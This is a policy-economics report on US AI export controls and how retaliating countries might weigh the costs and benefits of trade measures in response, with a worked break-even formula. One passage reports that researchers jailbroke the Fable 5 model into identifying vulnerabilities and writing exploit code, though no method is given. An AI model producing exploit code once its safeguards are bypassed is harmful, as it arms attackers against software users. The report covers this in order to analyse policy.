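# Economic costs and benefits of trade measures in AI export-control disputes

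## AI export controls and the trade measures taken in response

An AI export control is a government rule that bans or licenses the sale of AI chips, chipmaking tools, computing services or model access to foreigners. The United States wrote the most important of these rules, and since October 2022 it has aimed most of them at China. A country that loses access can respond with its own trade restriction, called a retaliatory trade measure, such as a tariff on the other country's goods or a ban on selling it a mineral its factories need. The controlling country is the one that imposed the AI export control, and the retaliating country is the one that responds.

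Retaliation usually costs both countries something and may not win a concession. Whether it is worth the cost depends a good deal on what the controls cover, how they reach goods that never pass through the United States, and which goods the retaliating country can withhold.

### What the controls cover

AI export controls began with chips. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors, needs thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. US rules restrict sales of the best ones to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies can also use chips without owning them, by renting time on them in a foreign data centre over the internet. Since November 2026, US rules have covered large rentals of this kind as well.

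The controls also cover chipmaking tools, because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. The tools include lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, and chip design software.

Access to AI models is the newest addition to the export controls. The user of a commercial model normally sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer, while the model stays on those servers. The US government did not treat that exchange as an export until June 2026.

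### Licences, and goods made abroad

Most of these rules require a licence rather than ban sales outright. Before a sale, the seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse. How close the requirement comes to a ban depends on BIS's review policy, which can range from case-by-case review to a presumption of refusal, and on how long BIS takes to decide. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites the center's March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies. Some 56 percent of them had average review times above 180 days, and 33 percent had waits of more than 300. For a product that a better one replaces within a year or two, a wait that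 long can have much the same effect as a refusal.

"Export" has a broader meaning in export-control law than in ordinary speech. A licence requirement typically also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which goods change hands or uses within a foreign country. Letting a foreign national see controlled technology can also count as an export, even inside the United States.

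BIS can also skip public rulemaking and tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, does not publish them, and often follows them with a public rule.

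US export controls would have much less effect if they applied only to goods shipped from the United States, since factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make many of the important products. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some goods made abroad. If a foreign manufacturer uses certain US technology, software or equipment to make a product, and the product and its destination fit the terms of the rule, the product falls under US jurisdiction and the manufacturer needs a US licence to ship it. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses some American tools, so the rule has a very wide reach. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. CSIS recounts that BIS asserted authority over ASML's equipment until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

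### Chokepoints and substitution

Both sides in these disputes look for a chokepoint, a good or service that few suppliers can provide and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Examples include ASML's machines and gallium, a metal used in some chips and in military electronics. China accounts for 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

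A chokepoint requires both a large market share and buyers who badly need the good. Economists measure that need with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. A bakery that can switch overnight from one mill's flour to another's has a high elasticity between the two. The elasticity is near zero for a factory making gallium arsenide chips, because no other metal can replace the gallium in them.

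The elasticity is usually higher over five years than over five weeks, because buyers with more time can redesign products, open mines and pay for research. The threat of a cutoff can be enough to start that process. CSIS notes that when the United States briefly restricted chip design software in 2025, the Chinese government moved funding to domestic suppliers, and the urgency continued after the restriction ended. This works against any country that uses a chokepoint, whether to impose export controls or to retaliate against them.

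### From the first chip controls to the 2025 truce

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of high-performance computing chips, advanced semiconductors and the equipment to make them to buyers in China. It acted without waiting for allies to agree, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Over the same period it added far more Chinese companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special licences to buy US goods. CSIS counts about 10 additions a year from 2014 to 2018, about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. AI accounts for only part of this increase, because many of the companies added later had helped Russia evade sanctions.

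China passed an export control law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American one. In 2023 it began applying the law to raw materials, requiring licences for exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its chip controls again, and China responded with a ban that applied only to the United States. The ban, Announcement No. 46, forbids exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also rules out, "in principle", exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and orders stricter checks on graphite.

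It is debatable how far these steps were reactions, since a government can prepare a measure for years and wait for an occasion to use it. In *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, Luck and Gray examined four episodes between August 2020 and February 2025 and found that Chinese controls on minerals often followed a US action within days. They read this as strong evidence that China's system developed in response to American moves. Four episodes is a small sample, but the timing is hard to attribute to chance.

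In 2025 the AI dispute overlapped with a general trade war, which makes it harder to tell which measures responded to which. On 2 April President Trump announced very high tariffs. China replied with tariffs that reached 125 percent on all US goods, put 28 American companies on its export control list and 17 on its "unreliable entity list", and required licences for several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. These measures all responded to tariffs, but in mid-May the US Commerce Department issued guidance on the Ascend, the AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei, and China then stopped exporting rare earths to every country. The United States responded with controls on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments agreed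 that China would issue rare earth licences and the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip less powerful than the company's best.

It lasted about three months. In late September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. Two weeks later, in October, China announced much wider rare earth controls, including its own foreign direct product rule, which claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. At the end of the month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule, and China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licensing it had introduced in April. In November China also suspended, until 27 November 2026, the clause of its December 2024 announcement that banned mineral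 exports. This report later examines whether retaliation led the United States to suspend its rule.

### The June 2026 order on access to models

On 9 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, whereas Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users.

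The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own reasoning. If Anthropic is right, the order prevented a lot of ordinary use by foreigners while keeping little dangerous capability from them.

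The order's legal basis also startled lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order, an is-informed letter, relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also never before treated remote use of software as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it was already claiming in the letter. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

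The dispute ended before a court could settle it. On 26 June the government exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The concessions came from the company, and no foreign government was a party to the agreement.

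The order lasted only nineteen days, but it gave more countries a reason to consider retaliation. Earlier controls had mostly affected China. This one fell just as hard on middle powers, countries with economic weight but no frontier AI developer of their own (in practice, most advanced economies other than the United States and China). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The European Union opened talks with the White House. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He spoke of strengthening Europe's own technology and announced no trade measure.

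Restrictions like those on Anthropic's models could be imposed again. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In October, the US government still had not published the framework under which it now reviews new models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that month that one unknown was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

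### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia's most powerful chips by the hour from data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

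On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule to close the remote-access gap in its chip controls, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than in the clusters that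 train frontier models. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among them.

The rule also applies after the chip is sold. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts, like those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

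A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one. BIS also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. In this case, the country imposing the export controls is threatening a trade measure to make third countries enforce them.

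The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

### China's reply so far

The next day, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". Neither ministry named a specific measure.

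On 24 November, China extended its pause on the mineral ban to 27 January 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The pause was due to expire on 27 November, and China could easily have responded by letting it lapse, which would have restored the ban without a new announcement. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

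The two-month extension, which followed a year-long pause, looks more like waiting than acceptance. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that it had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described the arrangement as a "re-escalation switch", for use if the next American chip measure goes further. As of 25 November, China had taken no countermeasure against the rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. The truce's tariff cuts and its pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls expire on 10 January 2027.

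### Kinds of retaliatory measure

Governments can also respond with measures other than restrictions on minerals. China used several on 5 August 2026, in a dispute over American restrictions on Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and routers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States, a security review of imported printers and copiers, a halt to some factory inspections by American certification agencies, and a ban on dealings with six US entities over their support for sanctions related to Xinjiang.

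Of the examples in the table, only the mineral ban was a response to an AI export control. The others come from related disputes, and one of them is a US measure against China. But a country cut off from chips or models could use the same instruments.

| Kind of measure | Real or proposed example | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban or licensing | China's December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, now paused | Wider US chip controls |
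| Tariff | China's 125 percent tariff on all US goods, spring 2025 | US tariffs |
| Import limit | China's security review of imported printers and copiers, August 2026, which could lead to limits | US restrictions on Chinese telecoms and other equipment |
| Regulatory action against a firm | China's addition of 17 US companies to its unreliable entity list, spring 2025 | US tariffs |
| Tax on services | Proposed: an EU levy on digital advertising revenue, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised in April 2025 in case trade talks failed | US tariffs |
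| Withheld equipment | US suspension of licences for machine tools and aviation equipment, spring 2025 | China's halt to rare earth exports |

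## Setting up the comparison: aim, baseline and break-even condition

Governments often restrict trade without first estimating whether the benefits will exceed the costs. Triolo (2026) complains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the American chip controls of October 2022. Erixon (2025) makes a similar complaint about advocates of retaliation in *Trade Retaliation*. After the US tariffs of April 2025, Erixon talked to officials in the European Commission and member states who were looking into retaliation. Few had a clear idea of which measures would improve US policy without harming Europe's economy.

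An estimate of a trade measure's net benefit can be positive or negative depending on whose gains and losses it counts, what the measure is meant to achieve, and what it assumes would have happened without the measure. These choices are best made before collecting any numbers, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whatever gives the preferred result.

### Whose gains and losses count

Most governments count effects on their own residents, but official guidance can be broader. In 2023 the US government revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version told agencies to consider effects on US strategic interests and, in some cases, on noncitizens living abroad. A peer reviewer of the draft argued in *Advice on Guidance* that the main analysis should cover only domestic effects. Counting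 foreigners' benefits might make international agreements easier to reach, but that depends on negotiation and compliance, which are uncertain.

The choice between a national and a world estimate matters a great deal for retaliation, because some of the effects are transfers. If France collects a billion euros in tax from American AI companies, France gains a billion, but for the world as a whole the payment cancels out, leaving the loss from people using fewer AI services. Lower risk from frontier AI, by contrast, benefits people everywhere, including in the controlling country, so one country's estimate leaves out most of the benefit. A world estimate must also include the damage that retaliation does to the controlling country, which the retaliating country would normally count only as leverage.

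A measure can make sense for each country that adopts it and still leave all of them worse off. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models countries that protect themselves from a dominant power by subsidising home alternatives and restricting foreign inputs. Each government ignores the effects on other countries, and together they destroy too much of the gains from trade. In the simplest version of the model, which covers financial services, every country cuts itself off completely, although all of them would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences.

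Coalitions have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026) covers 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven countries, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in the data. The EU needs the support of 15 members to make a formal finding of coercion under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, the law that lets it respond with countermeasures. The cost of responding can be just as concentrated. If the EU withheld chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands would bear much of the loss, whatever the EU total. An estimate for a coalition should therefore show the result for each member as well as the total, and say whether the winners will compensate the losers.

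### What the measure is for

Erixon lists two standard reasons to retaliate. A country may want something to trade away in negotiations, or it may want to show current and future aggressors that hostile acts have consequences. In AI disputes, retaliation could have at least two other aims: slowing frontier development and earning a larger share of the income from AI.

These aims call for different measures. To get a control reversed, the retaliating country needs a measure that hurts and that it can lift quickly, and it has to say what would lead it to remove the measure. To slow frontier development, it needs to restrict something that developers depend on, such as chipmaking equipment, and keep the restriction in place. A tariff on American whiskey might help with the first aim but would not slow frontier development. To raise income from a tax on AI services, the country has to keep the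 tax low enough that people still buy them.

Deterrence is the hardest aim to check, because it succeeds when a future control is never imposed. Triolo expects China's mineral licensing to constrain American action against China for a decade. That may be right, but there is no list of the controls Washington decided not to impose.

Officials also sometimes blur the aim. After the US tariffs of 2025, some in the EU said they were only "rebalancing" trade to make up for exporters' losses. The Atlantic Council called this a distinction without a real difference, but it matters for the estimate. If the aim is compensation, the measure has to bring in money, and damage to the other side is not a benefit in itself.

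In Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), the European Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen responds to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models by calling for both cooperation on powerful models and less dependence on foreign technology. A barrier to American AI services might help European suppliers, but it would make that cooperation harder to get.

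### What would happen without it

The baseline is what the retaliating country expects to happen if it does not retaliate. Using the world before the export control as the baseline would mix the losses from the control itself with the effects of the response.

The June order shows how much the baseline matters. The order ended without any foreign retaliation, and access returned on 1 July. If the EU had announced tariffs on 15 June, the return of access would have made them look like a great success.

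The loosening of American chip controls in 2025 is a harder case. The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* (2026) says that President Trump loosened restrictions in the face of Chinese retaliation, but also that American chip companies, especially Nvidia, persuaded him that they should be able to sell to China. China's retaliation deserves a lot of credit for the chip sales if Nvidia's arguments worked only because rare earths were running short, and little if Nvidia would have succeeded anyway.

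A government considering retaliation should compare it with the best alternative, which could be doing nothing, negotiating, subsidising domestic suppliers or buying elsewhere. In October 2026, talks with China got the EU more predictable licences for rare earths, according to the Global Trade Policy Observatory.

Because baselines are so uncertain, it is better to use several. Whittington, who commented on the baseline guidance in the draft of Circular A-4, discusses the strategic selection of a single baseline. In an export-control dispute, for example, a ministry that wants to retaliate can assume the control would be permanent, and one that doesn't can assume it would soon be lifted.

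### The break-even condition

The calculation needs seven symbols. The values below are invented, and readers can think of them as billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of retaliating that the country pays at once, including likely counter-escalation | 5 |
| p | Probability that the controlling country concedes | To be found |
| V | Value of restored access after a concession | 30 |
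| C | Running cost if the measure stays in place | 10 |
| D | Extra downstream income (from running, adapting and using AI) while the measure stays | 0, then 4 |
| R | Value of lower spillover risk (the chance that AI developed in one country causes harm in others) while the measure stays | 0, then 3 |
| S | Net value if the measure stays, equal to D + R − C | −10, then −3 |

Counter-escalation means further measures, not necessarily involving trade, that the controlling country takes in response to the retaliation. Erixon worried mainly that a trade war could put American security guarantees to Europe at risk. K includes a small chance of a large loss at its expected value, so a 10 percent chance of losing 20 adds 2 to K.

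After paying K, the retaliating country gets one of two results. With probability p the other side concedes, the measure ends and the country gains V. Otherwise the measure stays and the country gets S, which may well be negative. The expected value of retaliating is therefore

pV + (1 − p)S − K

Retaliation breaks even when this equals zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(V − S) = K − S. If V is greater than S, dividing both sides by V − S gives the break-even probability:

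p = (K − S) / (V − S)

Without side benefits, S is −10 and the break-even probability is 15/40, or 37.5 percent. Retaliation is worth its cost only if the chance of a concession is higher than that. Adding D = 4 and R = 3 raises S to −3. These side benefits don't cover the running cost, but they lower the break-even probability by about a third, to 8/33, or about 24 percent. Without them, doubling either of the costs, K or C, raises the break-even probability by a third, to 50 percent.

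The retaliating country might drop its measure as soon as the controlling country refused, rather than keep paying for one that had failed. S would then be zero and the break-even probability only 5/30, about 17 percent. But if the controlling country expects the retaliating country to give up quickly, it can wait, which lowers p.

The formula also assumes that the control would stay in place without retaliation. If there is a probability q that the controlling country would lift it anyway, retaliation has to beat the expected gain of qV from doing nothing. The break-even probability becomes (K − S + qV) / (V − S). In the example without side benefits, a 20 percent chance that the control would end on its own raises the break-even probability from 37.5 to 52.5 percent.

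Later sections cover how to estimate p, R and D. But p and V depend on each other, because a larger demand is harder to accept. Clayton and colleagues assume that a target complies only if compliance costs it no more than losing access to the other side's goods and services. In *Coercive Trade Policy*, Anesi and Facchini (2019) find that a country applying pressure may even demand so much that the target refuses, because the country applying pressure has reasons to use the demand as a signal. Suppose full reversal of a control is worth 30 and has a 30 percent chance of success. With K = 5 and S = −10, retaliation loses 3 on average. If the retaliating country asked only for an exemption for its own companies, worth 18 with a 60 percent chance of success, it would gain 1.8 on average.

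Concessions can also vary in size. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), an agreement ends the trade crisis at once, and the size of the concession is half the difference between the political pressure on the two governments. If the pressure is 20 on the government facing the demand and 8 on the one making it, the concession is worth 6. A harsher measure that adds 10 to both leaves it at 6. A harsher measure therefore increases V only if it adds more pressure on the other government than at home.

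No published study appears to combine all of these terms. Clayton and colleagues cover coercion and the defences against it, and their model can include harm that crosses borders, but they do not estimate what slower AI development would be worth. In July 2026, the German think tank cep found that the EU still lacked clear guidelines for applying countermeasures. The formula here only tallies costs and benefits, and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions an argument for or against retaliation relies on.

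### Seeking access and seeking a slowdown

If retaliation slows frontier AI development, the slowdown ends when the other side concedes and the measure is lifted. Restored access (V) therefore belongs to the outcome where the other side concedes, and any safety benefit from slower development (R) belongs to the outcome where it doesn't. A supporter of retaliation who adds the two together counts a benefit that the country will not get. In the example with side benefits, wrongly counting D and R alongside V when the other side concedes would lower the break-even probability from 24 to 20 percent.

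Restored access may even increase the risk, because it gives frontier developers more customers and more money to build the next model. V should be net of any harm this causes.

If R is large enough, the measure can benefit the country without any concession. With R = 20 and D = 0, S is 10, which exceeds the K of 5, so the country gains 5 even if p is zero. But if withholding equipment is worth it for the slowdown alone, it was probably worth it before the export control too, unless the control changed the costs. It is then unclear why the country waited for the control before acting.

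When S exceeds V, the country is better off if the other side refuses to concede. For example, if V = 4, S = 9 and K = 6, the expected value of retaliation is 3 − 5p, so retaliation is worthwhile only if the chance of a concession is *below* 60 percent. Such a country also has a credibility problem, because it would prefer to keep the measure after a concession, and a controlling country that realises this has little reason to concede.

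Analysts disagree about whether a country should want access to frontier AI or a slowdown in its development. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Leicht, 2026) argues that countries without frontier AI face its risks even when they are cut off from it, since criminals abroad can use it against them and foreign competitors can use it to undercut their exporters. Leicht concludes that such countries need frontier AI and an economy that uses it well, and that shutting it out would leave them further and further behind. The research organisation Forethought also put securing access first in its May 2026 advice to middle powers.

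The disagreement is partly about how much middle powers can slow development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that they cannot regulate models at the point of development, though their markets give them some influence over how companies deploy the models. If their influence on the pace of development is small, R is small and access is the better aim. A country that supplies something developers can't do without has more of a choice between the two aims.

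The conflict is also weaker if the country demands something different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. A country could in principle retaliate to get such an agreement, and V would then include some reduction in risk. But this would be a much larger demand than lifting an export control, so p would presumably be much lower.

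### Discounting, and deals that may not last

Discounting converts costs and benefits that arrive at different times to present values. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 100 received in thirty years is worth about 41 today. At 1.7 percent, the rate that *Advice on Guidance* discusses, it is worth about 60. The reviewer wanted agencies to test several rates, including 3 percent or more. The choice of rate matters most for R, if the harm that a slowdown prevents is decades away.

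The length of the delay usually affects V more than the discount rate does. In the example without side benefits, the concession might take two years and the country might pay 2 in running costs each year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, V is then worth 28.3 now instead of 30, and the running costs take off another 3.8. The break-even probability rises from 37.5 to about 44 percent, mostly because of the running costs.

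The controlling country may also bring the control back. CEPS (2025) doubted the value of any tariff deal with President Trump because he had already broken the North American trade agreement negotiated in his own first term. Suppose access is worth 10 a year for three years, with a 30 percent chance at the end of each year that the control returns for good. Ignoring discounting, V falls from 30 to 21.9 and the break-even probability rises to 47 percent. In AI disputes, this risk seems a more serious problem than the choice of discount rate, given how often the rules have changed since 2022.

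### Threats and the value of waiting

A threat that works costs much less than retaliation, because the country gains V without paying K. In Scandizzo (2026), *A Tariff Model with Bilateral Deterrence*, a country facing a possible tariff only has to signal credibly that it could carry out its countermeasures. But in the model the weaker country has to keep spending to stay credible, while the stronger one waits at no cost.

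A threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when retaliating would leave the country worse off. In the earlier case, p is 30 percent and carrying out the measure loses 3 on average. If a threat has a 25 percent chance of working, and the country always follows through when it fails, the policy is worth 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 3, or about 5. The country therefore gains by committing itself in advance. But once the threat has failed, it would rather back down and lose nothing, and the other side knows that. Following through then makes sense only if the reputation it builds is worth more than 3. The failure should also lower the estimate of p, since the governments most likely to concede would have done so when they heard the threat.

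A government can take steps between making a threat and carrying it out. The EU can open an examination under its Anti-Coercion Instrument and formally declare that coercion is taking place, and neither step imposes economic costs on the other country. China's short extension of its pause on the mineral ban is a similar step.

Waiting has value when the country can learn something in the meantime. Suppose p is 37.5 percent, the break-even level, so retaliating today is worth nothing on average. A month of talks would show whether the other government is divided, in which case p is 65 percent, or united, in which case it is 10 percent. Both are equally likely. If the government is divided, retaliation is worth 11. If it is united, the country doesn't retaliate and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 5.5, minus the cost of the month's delay.

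The gain comes from avoiding a K that the country could never recover. Scandizzo's model shows the same effect for a country considering a tariff with unrecoverable enforcement costs. In an illustrative calculation, the level of trade at which the tariff becomes worthwhile rises from about 42 to 78 as the volatility of trade rises from 10 to 30 percent a year. At 20 percent volatility, doubling the unrecoverable cost raises that level from about 53 to 72. Under this much uncertainty, a country is usually better off postponing a measure that barely breaks even.

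The longer a country waits, the longer it goes without access and the more time buyers of whatever it threatens to withhold have to find other suppliers. In April 2025 Bruegel researchers warned that ruling out retaliation would be a serious mistake for Europe, and said its strategic objectives justified the short-term costs. How long to wait depends a lot on the control. A government that waited out the June 2026 order soon regained access without doing anything, but the chip controls on China have lasted more than four years.

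## What an AI export control costs each side

V, the value of restored access in the break-even formula, equals the future losses the export control would cause if it stayed in place. Past losses don't count, because a concession can't undo them.

The costs of restricting chips and models have to be estimated differently. Chips are an input, so their value depends on what developers would have made with them. A model is a finished service, and users who lose it can usually switch to the next best one. The country imposing the control also loses, mainly in sales, even before anyone retaliates.

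### The value of access to chips

An estimate of what a chip export control costs the target country starts with how much more computing power the country would have had without it. Analysts usually measure this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

The most useful forecast for the November 2026 rule on remote computing is the one the Institute for Progress made in October, before the rule. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the institute expected China's AI computing to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Capacity rented abroad would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the total.

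If the rule stopped all of this renting and nothing replaced it, China would end 2027 with about 6 million H100-equivalents, 32 percent below the forecast but well above what it has now. Under the forecast, it would reach 6 million by May, so the rule would set it back seven or eight months. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the rule exempts some uses and BIS may grant licences.

Estimates of China's AI compute are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total at the time. Customs records give some support for smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent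 with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

The Institute for Progress's smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. It put the current share at 22 percent, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), and the institute forecast that smuggling would supply 7 percent at the end of 2027. Those shares imply about a million H100-equivalents now and roughly 600,000 at the end of 2027. Chips don't usually disappear that fast, so the two shares probably measure different things.

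### Replacing the lost chips

The cost also depends on how much of the lost computing the country can replace, and at what price. The 8.8 million forecast already includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, so only supply beyond it counts as a replacement.

Chinese factories can't quickly make many more AI chips. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Smuggling may get harder because the United States plans to increase its export-control officers abroad from 8 last year to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

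China's legal chip imports have more room to grow. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, and the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Those chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture itself this year. With H200s, Chinese developers could build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones for roughly 50 percent more money, according to an earlier analysis by the Institute for Progress.

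An example with invented prices shows how to estimate the value of access to chips. Renting an H100 for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so renting a million costs $17.5 billion. Suppose users who lose access can replace 30 percent of this computing at a 50 percent premium, an extra $2.6 billion, and lose the other 70 percent. If the computing produces output worth twice its rent, they lose $24.5 billion of output but save $12.3 billion in rent, a net loss of about $12.3 billion. Adding the premium, access to the million chips is worth about $15 billion a year.

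If rented capacity grows steadily, it averages 1.9 million H100-equivalents over 2027 in the Institute for Progress forecast. At $15 billion per million, V would be about $28 billion for that year, assuming the rule stopped all renting.

The estimated loss depends much more on what the computing is worth to users than on the share of chips they can replace. Raising the replaceable share from 30 to 70 percent lowers the loss per million chips from $15 billion to $11 billion. But if the computing is worth only 1.2 times its rent, nobody would pay a 50 percent premium for replacements, and the loss falls to $3.5 billion. Outsiders know less about the value of the computing than about any other number in the estimate.

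### Delayed models as a check

Another way to estimate V is to measure how long the control delays new models. This estimate should be used to check the first, not added to it, because the delay is one form the lost output takes.

Rented chips mattered to Chinese developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that the Chinese developer Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and now aims for the end of the year. The new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot, another Chinese developer, lost all foreign computing, the time between its leading models could increase from six months to twelve or more.

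These claims come from unnamed insiders. Cornelißen also attributes the delays partly to American measures against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Restoring access to chips would not remove those measures, so V should include only the part of the delay that the chip rule causes.

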